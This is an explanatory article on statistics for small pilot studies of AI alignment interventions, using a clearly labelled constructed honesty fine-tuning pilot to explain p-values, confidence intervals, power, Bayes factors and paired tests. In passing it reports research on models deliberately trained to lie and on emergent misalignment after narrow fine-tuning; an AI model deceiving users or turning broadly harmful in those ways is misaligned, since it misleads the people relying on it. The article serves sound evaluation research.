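# Statistical significance and practical magnitude in small pilot evaluations of AI alignment interventions

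## What does a small pilot of an alignment intervention measure?

AI alignment means getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. An *alignment intervention* is a change to a model's training, prompt or setting made for that purpose. Before a team spends a lot of money on one, it usually runs a *pilot*, a small first study, often with a few dozen test prompts and one or two models. Pilot write-ups tend to end with a sentence like "the intervention reduced deception, and the reduction was statistically significant". Readers often infer more from that sentence than it states.

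The easiest interventions to apply are prompts, such as an added instruction to answer honestly. *Fine-tuning*, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, takes more work. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried both on Anthropic's Claude models, along with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. Other interventions repair damage from an earlier training step. Dubiński, Betley and Sztyber-Betley (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three remedies for emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to turn broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour such as writing insecure code. A developer can dilute the bad data with harmless data, train on harmless data afterwards, or add a line to the training prompts that openly asks for the bad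 behaviour, in the hope that the model won't learn it as a general habit.

### From an intervention to a number

To measure any of these, a team needs test prompts, at least two *arms* and a *scorer*. The arms are the conditions the team compares, such as the model with and without the intervention. The scorer is whatever decides whether the model failed in each answer. An arm's *failure rate* is the share of prompts on which the model failed, and the measured effect is the difference between the two arms' failure rates. What that difference measures depends on which prompts, arms and scorer the team chooses.

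When a pilot uses prompts or a model chosen to leave room for improvement, the failure rate it measures describes those prompts and that model, and may be far from the rate in ordinary use. Wang's team built one of its five test sets only from multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 got right when the user asked neutrally and wrong when the user hinted at a harmful purpose, so the model's honesty rate on the set was 0% by construction before any intervention. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten alignment failures, and for each failure they picked a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. Both choices are sensible, since a test that the model already passes can't show an improvement.

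If a pilot compares a fine-tuned model only with the untouched model, the difference between the arms includes whatever any fine-tuning would have done. This was a concern in the honesty study because the researchers had trained three of the five models to lie, and further training on almost anything might have undone that training. Wang and colleagues therefore added comparison arms fine-tuned on computer code, ordinary instruction-following data and web text. Honesty fine-tuning clearly beat all of them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) still supports the concern. It describes a similar control in which models trained on Alpaca, a general chat dataset not designed for honesty, also scored high on honesty.

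Chen and colleagues used three kinds of scoring: fixed rules that check whether an answer matches, an *AI judge* (a language model that scores another model's free-form answers), and grading of a whole multi-turn transcript. Deception is hard to score because a false answer may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a test set that therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. The usual way to tell a lie from a mistake is to ask the model the same question with no pressure to lie. In two of their settings, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that the original model got right at least 75% of the time under neutral conditions. They counted the treated model as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure fell less than 20 percentage points below that neutral accuracy. A different cut-off would have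 given a different honesty rate.

The result is a pair of percentages. In that study, the honesty rate averaged over the five settings rose from 27% to 52% with the best fine-tuning method, and to 65% when an honesty prompt was added.

### Why first studies are small

Pilots are small mostly because good test items are expensive to make, since they need people who know the subject. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised tests of language models now often contain only tens to hundreds of examples per task. One of their examples is a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about 2 million dollars, or close to 4,000 dollars a contract.

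Alignment tests cost money to build. A scenario meant to elicit deception has to be realistic, and someone has to check that the model's false answers aren't just mistakes. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, fifty scenarios that each take half an hour to write and check would cost $3,750 before any testing. Sometimes the team also has to train the deceptive model first, as in most of the honesty settings above.

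Training runs add to the cost of a pilot. The automated researchers got about 30 minutes on one data-centre graphics chip per method, which is cheap, but the models were small (2 to 7 billion parameters) and the agents tried a great many methods. Even so, the benchmarks averaged only about 200 test examples, with a minimum of 25, partly because each evaluation also had to finish in roughly half an hour. A team with one idea, one larger model and a week to spare will often use fewer examples. This is reasonable, because most ideas don't work and writing 2,000 careful scenarios for each one before a first look would waste effort.

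### The example pilot

The following study is constructed. Nobody ran it, and its numbers serve only to illustrate the statistics.

Suppose a team wants a chat model to deceive its users less, so it fine-tunes the model for honesty in a single training run. The team also writes 50 prompts that each put the model under some pressure to say something it otherwise treats as false. The original and fine-tuned models each answer every prompt once, and an AI judge marks each answer as deceptive or not. Before looking at any results, the team decides to call the difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

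| Arm | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| With the intervention | 6 | 44 | 12% |

The *effect size* is how much the outcome differs between the arms, here 18 percentage points. The same counts also give a relative figure. Since 18 is 60% of 30, the intervention removed 60% of the deceptive answers. Chen's team reports its results in roughly this way, as the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes. "60%" sounds much more impressive than "18 points", but both describe the same nine answers.

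### The statistical terms, on these numbers

The team wants to use these 50 prompts to learn how the model behaves on prompts like them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large unseen population of possible questions. On that view, the fine-tuned model has some true failure rate over the whole population, and 12% is an estimate of it. Another 50 prompts from the same population would have given a somewhat different estimate. So would rerunning the same 50, since a chat model's answers usually vary from one run to the next.

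The *null hypothesis* is that the intervention has no effect, so the true failure rate is the same in both arms. The *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those the team observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Because it is calculated by assuming no effect, it is not the probability that there is no effect.

Fisher's exact test is a common choice for counts this small. Of the 100 answers, 21 are deceptive. If the answers were shuffled like cards and 50 were dealt to each arm, the deceptive ones would split at least as unevenly as 15 against 6, in either direction, in 4.8% of the possible deals, so p = 0.048.

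That is below the *significance threshold* of 0.05, so the result is *statistically significant*, though only just. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the threshold is part of a study's design and should be fixed in advance, whereas the p-value is a result, known only once the data are in. They also point out that the "other assumptions" go beyond the mathematics and include the assumption that the researchers did not choose which analysis to present after seeing the results of each.

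The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling. For a failure rate $p$ on $n$ prompts it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives about 6.5 points for the original model and 4.6 points for the fine-tuned one. If the arms are independent, the standard error of the difference combines the two:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{50} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{50}} \approx 0.079$$

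So the estimate of 18 points is typically off by about 8 points, which is a large error for an estimate of this size. The error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range. The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 2.4 to 33.6 points. Another method, which works better in small samples, calculates a Wilson score interval for each arm and combines the two, giving 1.9 to 33.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for single failure rates. The two results are close enough that either can be reported as "about 2 to 33 points".

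What the "95%" refers to is slippery. It describes the method: over many repeated studies, intervals computed this way should cover the true value about 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of being right. Greenland and colleagues offer a second reading that is often more useful. The interval collects the effect sizes that the data do not clash with badly. A team could test the hypothesis that the true drop is 5 points, or 10, or 30, in the same way as it tested zero, and the values that survive at the 0.05 threshold make up the 95% interval. Zero lies outside 2 to 33, which fits with the significant p-value. (Fisher's test and this interval are separate calculations, so close to the threshold they can disagree. Here they don't.)

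Treating the two arms as independent is a simplification, because they answered the same prompts, and when one model fails on a prompt, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. A paired analysis uses this correlation and usually gives a smaller standard error. But it requires knowing which prompts changed from deceptive to honest and which changed the other way, and the totals 15 and 6 do not show this.

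*Power* is the probability that a study gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. If the true failure rates are 30% and 12%, a pilot with 50 prompts per arm has only a little more than a 50% chance of a significant result on Fisher's test. If the true drop is half as large, from 30% to 21%, the power is about one in eight. A pilot of this size will miss most modest improvements, so a nonsignificant result would have been weak evidence that the honesty training did nothing.

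The capability check in the automated-researcher study had low power. Chen and colleagues wanted to reject any training method that damaged the model's general abilities, so they ran every trained model through three capability tests of 200 to 300 items. A method failed only if the 95% interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the untrained one. On the instruction-following test, which had 200 prompts, the best method scored lower than the untrained model for all ten alignment failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method still passed. Chen and colleagues say that at these sample sizes a method can pass the check despite a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, so the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities were unchanged. The example pilot has only a quarter as many prompts as the instruction-following test.

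### Whether there is an effect, and how large it is

A reader of the example pilot will want to know whether the honesty training reduces deception, and by how much. The p-value bears only on the first question. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, states that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. If the team had used 500 prompts and found the same 30% and 12%, the estimated effect would still be 18 points, but the p-value would fall far below 0.001 and the simple interval would narrow to about 13 to 23 points. The larger sample would make the estimate more precise without making the fine-tuning more effective.

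People often confuse statistical significance with practical magnitude. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* systematically reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read these statistics. It reports that people commonly take significance to imply a large or meaningful effect, and that even those with advanced statistical training make such errors.

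The confidence interval for the example pilot is much more helpful for judging whether the honesty training had an effect than for judging how large the effect was. The interval excludes zero, so "no effect at all" fits the data poorly, if the assumptions hold. But it runs from 2 to 33 percentage points, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. A 2-point reduction would prevent about 20 deceptive answers in every 1,000 prompts of this kind, which is trivial next to the 300 or so that the original model would give. A 33-point reduction would prevent about 330. (That is more than 300 because the starting rate is itself an estimate: 15 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%.) A team that would ship the fine-tuned model for a 15-point improvement but drop it for a 3-point one cannot tell from this pilot which of the two it has.

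## What does a statistically significant result establish?

The team can draw only a fairly modest conclusion from the example pilot's p-value of 0.048. If the honesty training had no effect and the test's assumptions held, about one pilot in 21 would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6. That is unusual enough to count as evidence against the training having no effect.

A statistically significant result also counts against the assumptions behind the test. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, quote the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's warning that a small p-value only signals a possible problem with at least one assumption, without showing which. If the AI judge were more lenient towards the fine-tuned model's writing style, p could be 0.048 with no change in honesty. McShane and colleagues add that researchers often commit a logical fallacy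 by taking the rejection of "no effect" as evidence for their favourite explanation. Here, that explanation is that the model learned honesty, but perhaps any fine-tuning would have produced the same result.

If the test's assumptions hold, a team that always uses a threshold of 0.05 will, in the long run, get a significant result in at most about 5% of its pilots of useless interventions. This does not mean that at most 5% of its significant results will come from useless interventions.

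### What p = 0.048 does not mean

Wasserstein and Lazar write in the American Statistical Association's statement that a p-value is a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, and not about the explanation itself. So p = 0.048 does not mean that the intervention has a 95% chance of working, though people often read it that way. If the team had only renamed the model's file and run the same test, the p-value could still have fallen below 0.05 by chance, as it would in up to one in 20 of a long series of such tests. Nobody would conclude from such a result that renaming files probably reduces deception.

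McShane and colleagues recount an experiment that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reported in 2004 on how common such misreadings are. Participants from psychology departments saw a simple test result with p = 0.01 and six statements about what it meant, all of them false. None of the 44 students rejected all six. Only 4 of the 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics did, and only 6 of the 30 who taught it.

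If the true effect is exactly the 18 points that the pilot measured, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time, not 95% of the time. The repeat is about as likely to land below 18 as above it, and the first result only just passed the threshold. By the formula for replication probability in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026), a first result would need a p-value of about 0.0003 for an identical repeat to have a 95% chance of reaching significance. Assuming a true effect of 18 points is also generous, because significant estimates from small studies tend to be too large. If the true drop is 9 points, only about one repeat in eight would reach significance.

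Real replication rates are also far below 95%. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) discusses a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of 45 original results with p between 0.005 and 0.05, 11 were significant again (24%). Of 47 results with p below 0.005, 23 were (49%). Lakens and colleagues suspect that some of the original researchers had tried several analyses until one gave a p-value just below 0.05, so the strength of the evidence may not explain the whole gap between the two groups.

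A significant effect can also be unimportant. With 5,000 prompts per arm, a fall in deception from 30% to 28% would give a p-value of about 0.03, lower than in the example pilot, though hardly anyone would notice the change. With 20 prompts per arm, a much larger fall of 20 percentage points, from 6 deceptive answers to 2, would give a p-value of 0.24.

### How many significant results are real?

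To convert a p-value into the chance that an intervention works, a team needs to know how plausible the intervention was before the pilot. Suppose teams try 1,000 interventions, of which 10% work, and each pilot has 30% power and uses the 0.05 threshold. The 100 working interventions produce 30 significant results, and the 900 that don't work produce 45. So only 30 of the 75 significant results (40%) come from interventions that work.

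In general, if $\pi$ is the share of tried interventions that work and $\alpha$ is the threshold,

$$\text{share of significant results that are real} = \frac{\text{power} \times \pi}{\text{power} \times \pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}$$

Raising the power to 80% lifts the share from 40% to 64%. Raising $\pi$ to one half, with power still at 30%, lifts it to 86%. In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) propose that researchers report the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one instead of relying on p-values alone. In the example of 1,000 interventions, these odds are 30 to 45, or 2 to 3.

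(The 45 false results include apparent harms as well as apparent improvements, because the test is two-sided. If a team would only ever report improvements, about 22 of them remain and the real share rises to 57%. That is still a long way from 95%.)

The weak point of this calculation is $\pi$, because nobody observes it. Machete objects that it is nearly impossible to find empirically, since the only tools for sorting true effects from false ones are the same statistical tests. He also objects that the formula uses one value for power, when power depends on the size of each effect. Lakens and colleagues ask whether the 10% refers to all hypotheses in science, those in one field, or those of one researcher. These are good reasons not to quote 40% as a fact about alignment research. But ignoring $\pi$ doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who concludes from p = 0.048 that the intervention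 probably works has assumed a value for it. A team testing honesty fine-tuning could reasonably assume well over 10%, since Wang and colleagues had already found that it helped on other models, while 10% may be too high for the fortieth variation on a system prompt.

### How far p = 0.048 can shift the odds

The 40% is an average over all significant results, including those with p = 0.0001. The team's own p-value was 0.048, which is weaker evidence of an effect than knowing only that p < 0.05. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) shows this with a simulated series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among the trials with p close to 0.05, at least 23% involve a useless drug, and typically close to 50% do.

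If a drug does nothing, a trial has a 1% chance of giving a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. A p-value in that range is also uncommon if the drug works, because a weak drug usually gives a larger one and a strong drug usually gives a much smaller one. Whatever mix of effect sizes Sellke and colleagues used, at most 3.7% of the trials of working drugs landed in that range. A result there can therefore favour a real effect by at most 3.7 to 1.

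That ratio is a *Bayes factor*: how probable the result is if there is a real effect, divided by how probable it is if there is none. The odds that the intervention works after the pilot equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the Bayes factor has a simple upper bound that depends only on the p-value:

$$\text{Bayes factor} \le \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p} \qquad \text{for } p < 1/e \approx 0.37$$

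Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, derives the bound as follows. If an intervention does nothing, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 everywhere. If it works, small p-values are more likely. A simple family of curves with that shape is $f(p) = \zeta p^{\zeta-1}$, where $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller $\zeta$ puts more of the p-values near zero. The Bayes factor is the height of the curve at the observed p-value. The curve most favourable to the intervention is the one with the greatest height there, which has $\zeta = 1/\ln(1/p)$, and substituting this value gives the bound.

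For p = 0.048, the bound on the Bayes factor is 2.5. Sellke also gives a rule of thumb that the typical Bayes factor is three quarters of the bound when tests of real effects have about 50% power or somewhat more. That would be about 1.9 here.

| Chance that the intervention works, before the pilot | After p = 0.048, at most | After p = 0.048, typically |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 17% |
| 25% | 46% | 39% |
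| 50% | 72% | 65% |
| 80% | 91% | 88% |

The "95% chance that it works" reading would be right only if, before running the pilot, the team had been about 88% sure that the intervention worked.

The bound assumes that all p-values are equally likely when there is no effect. Fisher's test only approximates this with counts as small as 15 and 6, and it errs towards larger p-values, so 2.5 may be somewhat too low for this pilot. The bound also assumes, roughly, that small effects are at least as likely as large ones. (Technically, $\ln(1/p)$ must have a decreasing hazard rate when the effect is real.) If every working intervention had an effect of the same favourable size, the limit would be the 3.7 from the drug simulation, and the 22% in the table would become 29%.

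Sellke describes a more realistic way for the bound to fail. Researchers may run a proper test only after preliminary data looked promising, which has already screened out the weak candidates. In his one-sided example with p = 0.04, the Bayes factor is at least 4.5, above the bound of 2.9. An alignment team that tried out the fine-tuned model for an afternoon before writing its 50 prompts may be in this position.

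The most disputed assumption is that an effect of exactly zero is plausible enough to take seriously. Machete, drawing on work by Deborah Mayo and David Hand, replies that p-values look weak in these comparisons because the calculation assigns a large prior probability to exactly zero effect. Spreading the prior smoothly over all effect sizes largely removes the conflict. With such a prior, the chance that the honesty training increased deception is only a percent or two. McShane and colleagues are far more critical of p-values than Machete is, but they also think an effect of exactly zero is implausible.

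Sellke and colleagues reasonably answer that "exactly zero" can stand in for "close to zero", as long as "close" means within about a quarter of a standard error, which is about 2 percentage points in the example pilot. The team therefore has to judge how likely it was, before the pilot, that the training would change the deception rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and almost certainly changes something in its behaviour, but many training methods could leave the deception rate within 2 points of where it started. For most pilots, the lump of probability near zero seems justified, and the 2.5 to 1 limit is a sensible default.

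### When a pilot is not significant

A nonsignificant result is even easier to overinterpret. Of the 1,000 interventions above, 925 give nonsignificant results, and 70 of those interventions work. A nonsignificant pilot result therefore lowers the chance that an intervention works from 10% to 7.6%, which is little reason to abandon it. Wasserstein and Lazar point out more generally that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. To show that an effect is negligible, a team needs a different kind of test and usually many more prompts.

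The same mistake comes up when a team compares two models. To extend the constructed example, suppose the team repeats the pilot on a second model and finds 15 deceptive answers without the training and 9 with it, a drop of 12 points (p = 0.24). The 95% interval for the second model runs from about −5 to 29 points, which easily includes the 18 points seen on the first. The team would therefore be wrong to conclude that the training works on the first model and fails on the second.

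To find out whether the models respond differently, the team has to compare the two drops directly. The drops differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 12 and a p-value of about 0.6, which is essentially no evidence that the models differ. Any write-up that sorts models into "responded" and "did not respond" by their separate p-values is open to the objection in Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern's 2006 paper, "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' Is Not Itself Statistically Significant," which McShane and colleagues cite.

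### The dispute over the threshold

If p = 0.048 is such weak evidence, perhaps 0.05 is the wrong threshold. Statisticians disagree about this, and the 1,000 interventions show what is at stake. With the sample size fixed and only the threshold changed, the averages are roughly:

| Threshold | Working interventions found (of 100) | Useless ones that pass (of 900) | Share of significant results that are real |
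|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 56 | 180 | 24% |

The best argument for keeping 0.05 is that everyone knows it, so a team can't quietly choose a threshold that suits its result. Machete adds that significance tests control an error rate without anyone having to guess $\pi$, and that a stricter threshold wouldn't fix the worse problems, such as searching the data for something significant or collecting more until p drops. These arguments support having a threshold more than they support 0.05 in particular. Machete notes that Ronald Fisher, who used 0.05 in his calculations, cautioned against prescribing any specific level. Machete also calculates the threshold that minimises the expected loss from errors in two illustrative cases, and it is above 0.07 in both.

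In 2017 a group of 72 researchers proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". According to McShane and colleagues and Lakens and colleagues, the group argued that p = 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 14 to 26, and that if one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, the lower threshold could reduce the share of significant results that are false to below 5%. The replication rates above are consistent with this argument. Under the proposal, the example pilot's result would be "suggestive", which seems fair.

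The share of significant results that are false is only that low when power is high. At the low power in the table, a third of the results significant at 0.005 are still false, and the pilots miss more than 90% of the interventions that work. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more data, according to Lakens and colleagues. At the earlier estimate of $75 each, the 70 extra prompts needed for every 100 would cost $5,250. Lakens and colleagues worry that this money would be taken from replications. The group of 72 expects the gains in efficiency to outweigh such losses, but the replies to the group seem stronger for pilots, since most teams would not buy the extra prompts.

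McShane and colleagues also found an odd consequence, which is that the order of two studies can determine whether they count as a discovery. Suppose one study of an effect gives p = 0.003 and another gives p = 0.03. If the 0.003 study came first, it counts as a discovery and the 0.03 study replicates it. If the 0.03 study came first, there was no discovery to replicate, although the evidence is the same.

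Lakens and colleagues want researchers to choose a threshold for each study and justify it before collecting data. The right threshold depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of error are, and it could be above or below 0.05. In animal research, for instance, a stricter threshold means using more animals. Lakens and colleagues would also drop the label "statistically significant" and have researchers explain what a result means in practice. The main difficulty is that the consequences of errors are often hard to specify. In drug development, for example, Machery thinks it more reasonable to keep false positives rare than to estimate the harm from each one. A team could also justify a threshold because it is convenient, though fixing it before the data come in reduces that risk. An alignment team can often roughly estimate the cost of a larger study, which makes this approach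 more practical for a pilot than for a published discovery.

McShane and colleagues want to abandon significance thresholds. They would treat the p-value as a continuous number and weigh it alongside prior evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and practical benefits and drawbacks. They would accept publishing a result with p = 0.2 if the question matters and the interpretation is accurate. Their argument against using p-values to screen early leads applies directly to pilots. A p-value is calculated by assuming no effect, so it has no general connection with a lead's potential benefit or chance of success. They recommend modelling the likely spread of effect sizes instead.

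Machete replies that somebody still has to decide, and that a yes-or-no decision based on a p-value has a threshold whether or not anyone discloses it. McShane and colleagues partly accept this. They allow thresholds on things people care about, as when a firm sends a costly offer only to customers it expects to be profitable. Using such thresholds seems right for alignment pilots too, but it is hard for a small team, because modelling the spread of effects requires either data from many earlier interventions or a guess.

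The last position was designed for pilots. Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, point out that a false positive in a definitive medical trial puts an ineffective treatment into use, while one in a pilot mostly wastes the money for the next trial. They cite recommendations for one-sided thresholds of 0.20 or even 0.25 in early studies, but they prefer to skip the test and report confidence intervals, including narrower ones at the 75% or 85% level. For the example pilot, an 85% interval runs from about 7 to 29 points. It is narrower than the 95% interval only because the method misses the true value more often.

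Lee and colleagues' own example shows the risk of a relaxed threshold. They treated the first 40 patients from a completed trial of leg ulcer clinics as a pilot. Among the 31 with full data, the clinic group scored 12.8 points higher on a 100-point health scale after three months (p = 0.065). Under a 10% threshold, this result would have led to a full trial. In the actual trial, the difference at twelve months was 3.3 points (p = 0.377). The early result may have been a false positive, or the benefit may have faded in the nine months between the two measurements.

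The extra false positives from a relaxed threshold are often acceptable when a team is only deciding whether to run a larger study. But AI teams don't always have to run one. A company can add a new system prompt to its product on the afternoon the pilot finishes, and then a false positive puts a useless intervention into use, as it would after a definitive trial. The case for a relaxed threshold therefore depends on a second study being run before the intervention reaches users.

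## Can the p-value be trusted with few prompts, one training run and an AI judge?

Arguing over thresholds means taking the p-value for granted. In the example pilot, 0.048 comes from Fisher's exact test on the two totals, 15 of 50 and 6 of 50. Other standard tests give different p-values for the same answers. All of them assume that the 50 prompts are unrelated to one another and that the AI judge labels both models' answers equally well. In a small pilot, a failure of either assumption can make the p-value far more misleading than a poor choice of test would.

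### Three tests on the same answers

The simplest test is the *normal approximation*. It compares the observed difference with the standard error that the difference would have if both models shared one failure rate, here 21 of 100 answers:

$$z = \frac{0.18}{\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.79 \times \left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}} \approx 2.21$$

A bell curve has 2.7% of its area more than 2.21 standard errors from the centre, so p = 0.027. But counts of deceptive answers are whole numbers and follow a bell curve only roughly, especially when the counts are small.

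Fisher's test doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it counts the possible ways to divide the 21 deceptive answers between the arms. The observed split of 15 to 6 gives a p-value of 0.048, a split of 14 to 7 would have given 0.14, and no split gives a value in between. Because the test can rarely hit 5% exactly, it usually gives false positives in fewer than 5% of studies of useless interventions, but it also has less power to detect real effects.

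Both tests treat the arms as separate samples, though both models answered the same prompts. *McNemar's exact test* is a paired test, which looks only at the prompts where the two models differed. Suppose the fine-tuned model was honest on 11 prompts where the original had been deceptive, and deceptive on 2 where the original had been honest. If the training had no effect, each of these 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 1, 13 and 78 ways for 0, 1 and 2 of the 13 to be worsenings, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2, in either direction, is

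$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 13 + 78}{2^{13}} \approx 0.022$$

With the same totals, the paired p-value depends on how many prompts both models failed:

| Prompts that both models failed | Improved | Worsened | Exact paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 11 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 0.078 |

A write-up that gives only the two failure rates therefore leaves out something the reader needs. (The 11-to-2 split corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the models' results, the low end of the range that Anthropic reports for frontier models.)

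The team has to choose its test before it sees the results. If the totals had been 14 and 6, the normal approximation would have given 0.046 and Fisher's test about 0.08, so a team choosing afterwards could have reported either a significant or a non-significant result. The paired test is the natural choice for a pilot that gives both models the same prompts.

### Which methods work with few prompts

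Statisticians can check a confidence interval by picking a true failure rate, simulating many datasets from it, and counting how often the interval contains that rate. This share is the interval's *coverage*. Bowyer and colleagues did this for 100 true rates, with 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

At small sample sizes, the simple interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contained the true value too rarely. So did the interval from the *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed answers many times and uses the spread of the results. The simple interval's problem is clearest when a model has no failures. If the fine-tuned model had deceived on none of the 50 prompts, its standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, as if the team knew the true rate exactly. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 7%.

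For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian interval as an alternative to the Wilson interval. It is calculated by treating all failure rates as equally likely at first, then updating on the data. For comparing two models, they recommend Bayesian intervals, in a paired version if the models answered the same questions. They found intervals from Fisher's test too wide, particularly in the smallest samples. On the example pilot's totals, the unpaired Bayesian interval runs from about 2 to 33 points, almost the same as the simple interval, so the choice between them hardly matters at 50 prompts and these failure rates.

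The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in very small samples. This improved quickly with more data, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the simple interval.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations for samples of 15 to 100 items. He also recommends the Wilson interval for a single failure rate, and he warns even more strongly against the bootstrap. In simulations of 50 pass-or-fail items, which included extreme pass rates such as 2% and 98%, the simple interval contained the true pass rate 87.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.2%. When he instead drew 50 items at random from real benchmark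 results, the simple interval contained the true rate 92.9% of the time, so the problem may be milder in practice.

Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired comparisons and prefers the Bonett-Price interval. This method adds two imaginary prompts to the data, one improved and one worsened, and then applies the simple formula. In his worst simulated case, the interval contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian paired interval. But the Bayesian interval detected real differences slightly more often, and at 50 items both had average coverage above 95%, so a team could reasonably use either. With 11 prompts improved and 2 worsened, the Bonett-Price interval runs from about 3 to 31 points.

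For the p-value, Arawjo recommends *mid-p*, a variant of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which makes the test less conservative. It gives 0.013 for the example pilot. The software library in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the ordinary exact version when fewer than 25 prompts changed, so it would use that version for the example pilot, where 13 changed. The library also reports a bootstrap interval with its paired tests, but neither set of simulations supports using one for a pilot of this size.

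### What counts as an independent observation

Two prompts are independent if, once the overall failure rate is known, the result on one doesn't help predict the result on the other. Prompts in a test set often aren't independent. A team that needs 50 prompts may write 10 scenarios and have a language model paraphrase each one to make five versions. If the model being tested lies to the customer in one version of a refund scenario, it will probably lie in the other four.

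Suppose, in the constructed example, that the 50 prompts came about this way and that results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The *design effect* is the factor by which this raises the variance of a failure rate. For groups of $m$ prompts with correlation $\rho$, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$$

Each arm then provides about as much information as 17 independent prompts (50/3). The standard error of the difference grows by $\sqrt{3}$, from about 8 to 14 points. The unpaired 95% interval runs from about −9 to 45 points, which includes zero, and the p-value is about 0.19. The answers are the same, but the earlier calculation counted the same information several times.

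In practice a team doesn't know $\rho$ and has to estimate it from the data. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which do this implicitly. Bowyer and colleagues give his formula as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(y_{i,t}-\bar{y})(y_{j,t}-\bar{y})}$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $N$ is the number of prompts, $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if the model failed prompt $i$ of scenario $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall failure rate. The sum goes through every pair of prompts that share a scenario. If the model tends to fail both or pass both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within a scenario are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For a comparison between two models on the same prompts, the team can apply the formula to the difference on each prompt.

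On some popular tests, Anthropic found that clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as ordinary ones, which corresponds to a design effect of more than 9.

The formula also needs many clusters, and a small pilot has few. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups of five questions each. With few groups, the clustered version of the simple interval was still too narrow, and so was a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage for every number of groups. A team with 10 scenarios and no statistician can use a cruder method and score each scenario as a single observation that either improved or worsened. By the coin-toss calculation, 9 improvements and 1 worsening give p = 0.021, while 8 and 2 give p = 0.11.

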